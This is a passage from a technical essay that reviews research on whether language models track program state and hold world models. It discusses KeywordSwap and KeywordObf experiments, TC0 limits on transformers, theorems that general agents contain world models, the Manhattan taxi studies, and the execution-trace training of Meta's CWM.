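GPT-5.2's 23-point drop can occur without rewriting the code, so it is weaker evidence that the model relied on surface patterns than it looks. GPT-5.2 scored just 76.2% on the original programs and inputs when the researchers changed the prompt to ask it to pay attention to types and report any exception the code raised. It wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, and the rest of the drop is unexplained. Its 99% score seems to depend on the benchmark's exact wording, so it might have memorised some of the items. The researchers also used each provider's default settings, so GPT-5.2 may have reasoned less than the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

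In another test, they changed some inputs so that the program crashed, and GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception only 14.8% of the time. The original prompt asks for an output value and never mentions exceptions. With an added instruction and one example, GPT-5.2 reached 80.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 48.6% to 98.2%. The models could usually predict that the code would fail, but had been answering the question as written.

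Orvalho and Kwiatkowska argue that this fragility comes from a lack of formal constraints, so larger models and more training on code won't fix it. Gemini 3 Pro's results in the table are hard to reconcile with that, since its score fell by less than one point after renaming and about three after restructuring. The two studies' results for Gemini 3 differ but may not contradict each other, because meaningless names and partly unrolled loops are harsher changes than the ones Spiess and colleagues made.

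### KeywordSwap and KeywordObf

The most thorough test of new rules comes from Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They used a small language with syntax like C's, and gave models its grammar, a complete set of formal rules and a program. They wrote the rules in two notations. "Small-step" semantics has 78 rules, each for one tiny step of a computation, while the K framework covers the same language in 36 coarser rules. In simplified form, the small-step rule for addition is

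$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma \rangle \to v_3}$$

where $\sigma$ holds the values of the variables. The part below the line means that if the program contains `v1 + v2`, and both are already numbers, the value $v_3$ can replace it. The part above the line defines $v_3$. The plus sign below the line is only a mark in the program text, and the one above it is arithmetic.

In the KeywordSwap condition, the researchers swapped the meanings of operators, so `+` computes $v_1 - v_2$. They also swapped multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". In the KeywordObf condition, they replaced operators and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appear in training data and whose meanings here are defined only by the rules.

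Here is what happens to a two-line program, leaving out the declarations.

| Line | Standard rules | KeywordSwap |
|---|---|---|
| `x = (8 + 2)` | x is 10 | x is 6 |
| `y = (x * 2)` | y is 20 | y is 3 |

Under KeywordObf, the program would have strange characters in place of `=`, `+` and `*`, but would still end with 10 and 20. Real code can also redefine symbols. In Python, for example, a programmer can define a class of objects for which `+` subtracts, and an agent working on that code would need to use that meaning when predicting what the code does.

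The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. The researchers used 162 short programs adapted by hand from coding problems, with a median of 19 lines, and replaced the meaningful variable names with random strings. They also used 165 programs that a language model had translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines, and 165 that a random generator had produced, with a median of 794 lines.

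They tested eleven models. In a preliminary check, most of the models matched formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so unfamiliar notation probably doesn't explain their later failures. These are some of the results for the short programs with small-step rules.

| Model | Standard | KeywordSwap | KeywordObf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
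| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B almost never gets a program right once the familiar symbols change meaning. The paper's title fairly describes that model but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost one point. The oddest result is from QwQ 32B, which scored 71% instead of 7% when the rules for the same swapped symbols were written in the K notation. So it could follow the new meanings, but whether it did depended on how the rules were presented.

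On the long, randomly generated programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with standard small-step rules, 39% under KeywordSwap and 47% under KeywordObf. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 17% and 23%. The KeywordObf scores are hard to interpret because the rare characters roughly double the length of these programs in tokens, the units of text that a model reads. GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't improve when Thimmaiah and colleagues used single-token symbols instead, but they ran that check only on the short programs, so the extra length could still have lowered scores on the long ones.

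In two further tasks, models had to identify the rules themselves. One task was to list the rules that apply to a statement, in order. The swap barely affected the best models' scores. Under small-step rules, GPT-5-mini scored 80% before the swap and 81% after. This is a weaker test, since a model can often find the rule for `+` by looking for one that contains a `+`, without working out what the rule does. The other task was to write out the whole execution, with every rule and intermediate state. Only four models got any programs right, and the best score was 35%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved under both altered conditions. It scored 32% with standard rules, so the altered meanings can't explain its low score.

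### Predicting errors under stated rules

Low scores on these tasks might reflect the difficulty of a long computation more than trouble with new rules. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore set a much simpler task in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. The model had to predict whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error, and if it stopped with an error, which rule it broke. They took 491 valid programs from the earlier study and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, taking the remainder of a division by zero, and use of an undeclared variable. Random guessing scored about 17%.

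They tested only open models. These are results for the short programs with small-step rules.

| Model | Standard | KeywordSwap | KeywordObf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 87% | 78% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 97% | 78% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |

Across all the models and both notations, the median loss on short programs was 19 points under KeywordSwap and 32 under KeywordObf. The two conditions don't affect this task equally, so this result may not contradict the earlier finding that swapped symbols do more harm than new ones. KeywordObf replaces every operator and keyword, including `break` and `continue`. KeywordSwap leaves `break`, `continue` and the remainder operator `%` unchanged, so division by zero is the only one of the five faults that it disguises. A faulty `3045 /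 0` becomes `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless if read by the usual rules.

There are equal numbers of valid programs and of each kind of faulty program. A model that ignored the swap would therefore lose about a sixth of its score, or 17 points, by missing the divisions by zero. The three strongest models lost 18 to 27 points on the short programs, which is about what we would expect if they had ignored the new rules. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on division by zero fell under KeywordSwap. On the long generated programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 31 to 33 points, so it must have failed on other programs there too.

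### Interference or the absence of a model

People also make mistakes when familiar symbols change meaning. A good programmer reading twenty lines in which `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than" would probably make some, but that wouldn't show that they can't follow code. A model's lower score under KeywordSwap may likewise come from an old habit interfering, rather than from lacking a way to work out what a program does. None of these studies gave the altered programs to people, so there is no human score to compare with.

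I think a model can fail KeywordSwap and still execute code by rule. An ordinary C interpreter would fail it badly, because it always adds when it reaches a `+`. Yet the interpreter computes the next state from the current state and the statement being executed, which is what a world model of program execution has to do. Failing KeywordSwap shows that the model didn't take its rules from the prompt. Rewriting the program is a fairer test of execution, since an interpreter would pass it.

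The scores also don't show whether a model ignores the new rules or follows them but often slips. Suppose a program uses swapped symbols ten times, and a model reverts to the old meaning 30% of the time. If the slips are independent, the model's chance of avoiding all of them is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. It would then score about the same as DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, despite following the new rules 70% of the time.

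We would learn more from the particular wrong answers than from an accuracy score, which counts them all as equally wrong. In the two-line program, a model that answers 6 and 12 has followed the new rule for `+` but the old one for `*`, as we would expect from interference. A model that answers 10 and 20 may have executed the program correctly by the old rules, as the interpreter does. An answer such as 6 and 4 doesn't fit any mixture of old and new rules, and would suggest that the model wasn't executing the program reliably.

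KeywordObf provides some evidence about interference because its characters have no familiar meanings that could confuse a model. On the short programs, GPT-5-mini lost 21 points under KeywordSwap but only one under KeywordObf, and QwQ 32B lost 91 points under KeywordSwap and 12 under KeywordObf. Interference would explain this pattern well, but it can't fully explain the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which lost 29 points under KeywordObf even when it worked step by step. Doing well under KeywordObf also doesn't show much about how a model executes code, since the model can translate the characters back into ordinary C and then rely on familiar patterns.

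A better experiment would use an operation that has no symbol in common languages, such as one that turns $a$ and $b$ into $3a - b$. Programs whose overall behaviour is unfamiliar would use this operation throughout, written as a new character in one version and as `+` in another. A third version would write out the same calculations in ordinary C, to check that the model could do the arithmetic. If a model did well with the new character and badly with `+`, that would suggest that the usual meaning of `+` was interfering. If it did badly with both but well with ordinary C, it would seem unable to apply a new rule even when no old meaning competed with it.

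### Whether written reasoning closes the gap

Working step by step helped models without special training in reasoning predict the final values of variables when programs used new symbols (KeywordObf), but not when they used swapped ones (KeywordSwap). Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 12% to 48% under KeywordObf but fell from 5% to 2% under KeywordSwap. This may be because models look up the meaning of an unfamiliar symbol but don't check a familiar one such as `+`.

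Working step by step helped most models predict errors in short programs under both KeywordSwap and KeywordObf. With small-step rules, it raised Ministral 3 3B's score from 41% to 75% under KeywordSwap and from 21% to 64% under KeywordObf. But the model's score with standard rules also rose, from 46% to 89%. A model that ignored the swap could still get about five sixths of this task right, so the gain under KeywordSwap doesn't show that Ministral had begun to follow the keywords' new meanings.

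Some models trained to reason at length do much better at predicting final values with swapped symbols, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost entirely closes the gap on short programs. But DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B, which were also trained this way, scored 3% and 7% with swapped symbols in the small-step notation. Thimmaiah and colleagues didn't run the reasoning models with reasoning turned off, so it's unclear how much of Gemini's success comes from the written steps.

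On the long programs, Gemini again does worse when the symbols are swapped, scoring 39% instead of 69%. These programs execute a median of 86 assignments, so if errors are independent, an extra error in fewer than 1% of assignments would be enough to cause this drop. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini handles long programs differently. Small errors would add up in the same way for an agent that had to predict a long run of code with unusual conventions.

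There is very little evidence on newer models. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 questions about logic and circuits, seven of which redefined an operator or a component. Claude and GPT each got six of the seven right, and Gemini got five. One question asked the models to simplify $AB + A'B$, where $+$ means "or" and $A'$ means "not A". It defined $AB$ as "A or B" instead of the usual "A and B". Under the new definition the expression is always true, but GPT and Gemini used the ordinary meaning and answered $B$.

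Claude made a different kind of mistake. The question described a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the definition of an AND gate. Claude rejected this description and used the standard one. It had evidently noticed the conflict, so more careful reasoning would not necessarily have prevented the error.

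## What theory says about tracking state and inferring a world model

Language models may struggle with long programs partly because of their design. Most are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. A layer works on every position in the text at once, but it can use only what earlier layers have computed. A fifty-layer network that does one step per layer therefore can't finish a hundred-step calculation in a single pass if each step needs the result of the one before.

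Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC$^0$ in a single pass, provided that its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. These are problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input's length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, finds that essentially all known results put transformers inside TC$^0$ if they don't write out intermediate steps.

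### Keeping track of five items

The standard hard case for state tracking is working out the final order of five items, such as ABCDE, after a series of swaps. Tracing a Python loop that swaps elements of a list is the same problem.

| Step | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | CBADE |

If both swaps of positions 1 and 2 come first, they cancel out, and the remaining swap gives ACBDE instead. So the result depends on the order of the swaps as well as how often each occurs. A simpler task, such as deciding whether a light is on after many flips of its switch, only requires counting. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a single transformer layer can do this by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd.

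Five items are hard to track because the task can't be broken down into counters, as it can for three or four. For three, where order also matters, a network could keep a two-way switch that records whether the number of swaps so far is odd, and a three-way counter that runs forwards or backwards depending on the switch. Four items need a more elaborate arrangement of the same kind. A 1986 result by David Barrington implies that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width could track five items over runs of every length only if TC$^0$ were equal to NC$^1$, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. Liu and colleagues say that whether the two classes are equal is a major open question, and that the conjectured answer is no. The August 2026 overview still describes the gap between TC$^0$ and much larger classes as a belief, so the limit rests on a conjecture.

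The limit also concerns what happens as runs get longer and longer. A network can combine swaps without knowing the order of the items, by working out the joint effect of each neighbouring pair, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can do this for any system with finitely many states, with a depth that grows only logarithmically with the run's length. A network with dozens of layers might therefore have enough depth for long runs. The theory doesn't give a length at which any real model must fail, so it can't by itself explain why models score so badly without written reasoning, especially on short programs.

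### Writing the state down

The limit applies to a single pass. If a model writes BACDE after the first swap, it can read the new order from the text. It then has to work out only one swap before it writes again, and a fixed number of layers is enough for that.

Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer's power depends on how many intermediate steps it writes. According to a summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input lets it solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no bound on the steps, it can simulate any Turing machine. The proofs typically work much like the swap example, with the written tokens holding the machine's state while the network carries out one step at a time. They establish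 that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

For each written step, the network needs only the current state and the effect of one instruction, which is all that the definition of a world model requires. A model that writes traces, as CWM does, could therefore predict single steps very well and still be unable to predict many steps ahead without writing out the steps in between. If an agent's choice depends on a long chain of consequences, some of that chain should appear in its written reasoning, unless the chain has a shortcut. A transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly would be one exception. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes such designs as a way to get more sequential steps without writing them out.

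### Shortcuts that work on short runs

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a network that reproduces every state of a run using far fewer layers than the run has steps. They exclude plain memorisation, which would need an impossibly wide network. For example, five items allow ten possible swaps of two items, so there are $10^{20}$ sequences of twenty swaps.

Some shortcuts need far fewer layers than combining swaps in pairs. For an agent that moves left or right along a line with a wall at each end, two layers are enough, no matter how long the line or the run is. In theory, these shortcuts are exact, at least for runs of the length the network was built for.

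The shortcuts that networks learn are less reliable. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a wide variety of these tasks. Ordinary training found shortcuts, but they generalised poorly to unfamiliar data, including runs of lengths that hadn't appeared in training. The light switch example suggests how this could happen. If no training run has more than 40 flips, a network can learn which totals up to 40 are odd without learning what to do with 41. When the researchers instead trained networks to write intermediate states and attend mainly to recent text, the networks learned the step-by-step method.

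This makes trace prediction a weaker test of how a model works. Liu and colleagues required the network to give the state after every step, and a network using shortcuts could still do it. A complete, correct trace produced in one pass therefore doesn't show that the model worked out each state from the one before. Runs longer than any in training make a better test, but a failure might still have a cause other than shortcuts, such as positions in the text that the network never learned to handle.

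### A theorem about capable agents

Even if an agent can track the state of its environment, it may not need to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without an internal model. A coding agent that reruns the tests after every edit fits this description fairly well.

Richens, Abel and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a sufficiently general agent must have a model of its environment. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited for a similar conclusion, but they point out that under that theorem, even an agent that always does the same thing would count as a model of its environment. Their own theorem is based on how well the agent performs and requires no assumptions about its architecture or training.

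The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it sees the whole state. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal consists of conditions to meet now, at the next step or eventually. It can put conditions in sequence and offer alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. The agent must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal of depth $n$ or less, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate.

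Write $P$ for the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An experimenter gets the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose a test suite passes 70% of the time on an unchanged repository because one test is unreliable. The experimenter doesn't know this figure, but the agent needs to have learned something about it. The agent's goal is to run the suite ten times, and its first action commits it to winning either if the suite passes at most $r$ times or if it passes more than $r$ times.

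When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" wins 65% of the time, so a perfect agent picks it. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" wins 62% of the time, so the agent switches. The switch happens at the median number of passes, which is $P(n+1)$ rounded down, where $n$ is now the number of runs. So $P$ must lie between 7/11 and 8/11, or roughly 0.64 and 0.73. The experimenter learns this range from the agent's choices, without running the tests. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

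For $P = 0.7$, the theorem's maximum error falls with the depth of the goals and rises with the failure rate.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

An estimate that could be off by 0.68 is nearly worthless, but even an agent that fails most of the time must have learned a good deal if its failure rate is no higher on very deep goals. Rare events are an exception. If a command corrupts the repository once in a thousand runs, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 50 could be wrong about that probability by about 0.007, seven times its true value.

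Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### What the theorem doesn't show

The paper states that it proves a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". For example, if the policy were a giant lookup table listing the right first action for every bet, an experimenter could recover 0.7 from it in the same way, even though looking up an action involves no prediction. Each choice reveals only which of two outcomes is more likely. The experimenter gets the probability by combining many choices, so it need not be present anywhere in the network while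 the agent makes any one of them.

The bets must also require the agent to commit with its first action, before it has seen any results. An agent that could run the suite a few hundred times before choosing, as coding agents usually can, would win without having learned anything in advance.

Another problem is that depth counts conditions, not actions. "Make the failing tests pass" is a goal of depth one, even if the agent runs two hundred commands. At depth one, the theorem gives no useful bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. A high score on a benchmark of software issues therefore doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, however hard the issues are.

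A repository also isn't much like the environment the theorem assumes. Agents see only part of it, dependencies change, and some actions, such as publishing a package, can't be undone. Nobody has measured a coding agent's failure rate over the goals the theorem requires, and doing so for ordinary deterministic code would gain us little. When an outcome is certain, $P$ is 0 or 1 and the maximum error is zero, but the experimenter's bets then only reward the agent for predicting the code's output.

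### Weaker assumptions

Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, but admits that this result is "somewhat counterintuitive". It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent could achieve a goal without knowing that it had. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, it wouldn't need to know the hidden rules.

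*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good performance only on average, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. Nayebi proves that agents that see only part of their environment must keep some memory that separates histories with different futures. But this holds only for differences that the tasks test. For example, an agent doesn't need to track whether two variables refer to the same list if its tasks never depend on it.

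In a third extension, *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether a real agent could meet the original condition at every depth. They prove that if an imperfect agent acts only on the current state and the goal, then for any fixed fraction of the best possible success rate, there is a goal deep enough that the agent's success rate falls below that fraction. They therefore certify the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. Their published procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, which would be a drawback in most environments but not in code, where an interpreter can supply it.

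*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) is the extension closest to language models. It proves that agents that can carry out a range of intentions given in language must have partial world models covering the actions relevant to those intentions. Its experiments use robots at a table, not software.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) also provides some evidence from trained agents. It extracts a world model from an agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The agent controlled a simulated two-joint arm and had trained on only four target positions, without being taught to predict the arm's motion. A new controller trained inside the extracted model did nearly as well as possible on all three test tasks. Agents with larger networks tended to perform better and to have more accurate models. This makes it more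 plausible that competence and knowledge of the environment grow together even when the theorem's conditions don't hold. However, here too the experimenters used the model, and the agent may not have used it itself.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

A model can also perform almost perfectly and still seem to represent its environment very inaccurately. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. They trained one model on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

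Producing legal next steps is weak evidence that a model has a world model. The researchers show this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore compared longer continuations. For the compression test, they took two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checked whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. For the distinction test, they took routes that lead to different states and checked whether the model correctly identifies which continuations are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of real differences that the model identifies, and precision is the share of the differences it identifies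 that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The weakness also showed up when they forced the models to take detours. When they replaced a tenth of the shortest-path model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model's share was still 51% with three quarters of its turns replaced.

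These results don't contradict Richens and colleagues. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a good taxi driver has an accurate map, because reaching a destination is a goal of depth one.

Both tests would also work on programs, which Vafa and colleagues didn't study. To test compression, one program could run `x = 2` and then `x = x * 3`, and another `x = 10` and then `x = x - 4`. Both leave `x` at 6, so a model should make the same predictions about any code that follows. Similarly, a coding agent might create a file under its final name, or create it under another name and then rename it. The project's software tests should give the same results either way, and the agent should predict this.

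A distinction test would catch errors that a question about current values would miss. Printing the variables gives the same output after `p = [7]; q = p` as after `p = [7]; q = [7]`. But after `q.append(1)`, `p` is [7, 1] in the first program, where the two names share a list, and still [7] in the second. A model that confuses these states could get every current value right and still get `p` wrong after the append.

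### A faithful map, badly used

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (September 2026) looked inside the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion, that it had a map and used it. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. At intersections their probe had not been trained on, they could also recover the destination of a legal move in 89% of cases. When they edited the activations to put the taxi somewhere else, the model usually chose the right move for the new location.

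The model's mistakes came mostly from losing track of its location. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, where they interfere. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the true location gets weaker, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. In the compression test, however, the model had the right intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs that the researchers inspected, including the 94 it failed because the continuations were hard. When the researchers kept the routes fixed but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

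That is a serious objection to treating a low compression score as proof of an incoherent map, and anyone who applies the test to programs should first check that the model can handle the continuations. But the objection doesn't fully explain the low score, since constantly reinforcing the correct location raised it only from 0.52 to 0.69. It also doesn't explain the poor results of the models trained on shortest paths. In the smaller of these, only 13% of intersections passed the 90% mark, and the researchers could recover just 24% of the streets.

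Depth also seems to matter here. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the Manhattan experiment with 48 layers, compared with 12 in Vafa and colleagues' smaller networks. Adding layers improved performance substantially, but making them wider hardly helped. We would expect this if tracking a location takes many steps that each depend on the one before.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new question. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. But when they fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Kepler had already shown that orbits can be predicted well without Newton's laws. In the board game Othello, their models tended to treat positions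 with the same legal moves as alike. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, but that model also had a detailed map. The grouping made it less harmful for the model to confuse two intersections, because a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one.

Even having a faithful map doesn't amount to planning. Beckmann and colleagues describe two mechanisms behind the taxi's choices. One favours moves that are legal at the current intersection, and the other favours moves toward the destination. Neither compares where different moves would lead. The shortest-path models also have the second mechanism, and they find their way across Manhattan with almost no map.

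## Meta's Code World Model: how it was trained and where its predictions fail

The taxi models learned from lists of turns that didn't include the taxi's location. CWM's training data, however, include the values of a program's variables at almost every line, so the model can learn to predict each state from the previous one, which is already in the text.

*CWM* describes a 64-layer transformer that can read up to 131,000 tokens at once. Meta first trained it on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on another 5 trillion in mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and final tuning that adds large amounts of specialised data. About 30% of the mid-training data consisted of execution traces, records of agents at work, and related material. Final tuning included reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding, maths and software engineering tasks and was rewarded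 for correct solutions.

### What a trace contains

Most of the traces come from more than 120 million Python functions that Meta collected online. Meta generated inputs for them by trying many values automatically and by asking Llama 3 70B, then recorded the local variables before each line ran. It also traced solutions to programming contest problems, including wrong ones, and the unit tests in more than 21,000 ready-to-run copies of software repositories. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, used the recorded traces to write another 75 million examples that describe a run in ordinary English.

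A trace is a series of frames. Each frame gives an event (such as a call or a return), the local variables, and the source line about to run. Here is the trace of `f(1, 2)` for the factorial function `f(a, b)` used earlier, with two dots for any value that hasn't changed.

| Event | Local variables | Source line |
|---|---|---|
| call | a: 1, b: 2 | `def f(a, b):` |
| line | a: .., b: .. | `y = a` |
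| line | a: .., b: .., y: 1 | `for i in range(b):` |
| line | a: .., b: .., y: .., i: 0 | `y += y * i` |
| line | a: .., b: .., y: .., i: .. | `for i in range(b):` |
| line | a: .., b: .., y: .., i: 1 | `y += y * i` |
| line | a: .., b: .., y: 2, i: .. | `for i in range(b):` |
| line | a: .., b: .., y: .., i: .. | `return y` |
| return | value: 2 | `return y` |

CWM receives the source code and a starting point, and generates everything else, including the source lines. After each `for` line, it must predict whether the loop continues or ends, which depends on `i` and `b`.

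Each frame uses dots for unchanged values, so it isn't the complete snapshot of the state that Rahmani calls it. After the first pass, `y` is still 1, but the model has to retrieve that value from two rows earlier. This is much easier for a transformer than working out a value that appears nowhere in the text, so the model still relies mostly on the trace to keep track of the state.

The traces omit global variables, so if a function returns `price * RATE` and other code has changed `RATE`, the trace may not show why the function returned that number. The traces also omit effects outside the program, so a function that deletes a file can have the same trace as one that fails to delete it.

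### Records of agents at work

The second large dataset covers some of what the traces omit. Meta had an agent work on software projects inside containers, which are isolated environments with the project's code and everything needed to run it. The agent used Llama 3 70B or a large Qwen model, and its work produced 3 million records from 3,150 repositories. In 45% of the records, the agent tries to repair a bug that Meta had inserted, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a `return` statement. In the rest, it works on a real issue from GitHub. Meta kept the failed attempts because it wanted CWM to learn how the environment responds to all sorts of actions.

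Meta trained CWM to predict both the agent's commands and the environment's replies, but left half of the replies out of the training loss because they were repetitive. The same network is therefore both a policy and a world model, but the training doesn't require it to predict a reply before choosing a command. Meta's accuracy figures for state prediction cover only Python programs, so they don't show how well CWM predicts terminal output.

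### Accuracy with and without the intermediate states

Meta tried four ways of getting CWM to predict outputs on CRUXEval.

| How CWM answers | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to the return value, in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Answers an ordinary prompt directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Writes the full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasons in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

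The final model uses an average of 497 tokens for a full trace and 1,164 for written reasoning. Tracing was the most accurate method until reinforcement learning, which raised the accuracy of written reasoning by 11 points and barely changed that of tracing.

CWM scores almost 30 points higher when it writes out the trace than when it jumps straight to the return value. The network may be unable to work out much of a run without writing down the states. But CWM's training traces didn't skip from a call to its return value, so the gap could also come from the unfamiliarity of the direct task.

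In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) gave CWM practice it had lacked by fine-tuning it on traces that often required it to predict a distant state in one step. In these traces, which totaled 50 billion tokens, the next state depends on a debugger command. A debugger lets a programmer pause a program and move through it. One command runs a whole function call as a single step, another runs to the end of the current function, and a breakpoint stops the program at a chosen line.

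After this fine-tuning, CWM predicted 77.9% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it jumped straight to the return. It scored 83.2% when the prompt included the return line, but that line reveals which `return` statement the program reaches. The 77.9% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with 58.1%, and it shows that much of the original gap came from lack of training on this task. The fine-tuned network can evidently work out much of a short run without writing out the steps, though it may use shortcuts such as the factorial formula instead of computing the real intermediate states. Accuracy fell as the jumps skipped a larger share of the run.

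When CWM writes the full trace, most individual frames are right. On CRUXEval, 96.9% of its states and 96.5% of its source lines exactly matched the real run, and 88.0% of its final outputs were correct. A state and its line together take about 23 tokens, so a typical trace has around 20 frames. If errors in different states were independent, only about half of such traces would have every state right ($0.969^{20} \approx 0.53$). The much higher share of correct outputs suggests that errors cluster in a minority of traces, as they would if one wrong value caused more later in the trace.

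One of Meta's examples shows this. A function receives the strings 'hosu' and 'o', and its first line is `i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)`. The position of 'o' is 1, and 4 divided by 3 rounds down to 1, so `i` should be 0, but CWM's trace had it as 1. Every later frame followed correctly from that mistake, so the predicted return value was 'osu' instead of 'hosu'. The trace format has one frame per line, so the model had to do a search, a division, a subtraction and a comparison at once. When it reasoned in ordinary language, it did these one at a time and got the right answer.

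In another example, a function inserts elements into a list while looping over its positions. CWM followed every insertion correctly in its trace but made a mistake in its reasoning, where it wrote out a list that began with four 1s and then took the fourth element to be 3.

Rahmani tested how often crowded lines cause CWM's errors by rewriting programs that it had got wrong. The rewrites moved nested expressions into separate assignments, which gives each intermediate value its own frame, and turned some string searches into loops over characters. CWM's CRUXEval score rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, so the rewrites fixed over a third of the failures. This probably overstates the benefit, because Rahmani rewrote only the failed programs. The score therefore could not fall, although CWM might have got some of the other programs wrong in the longer form.

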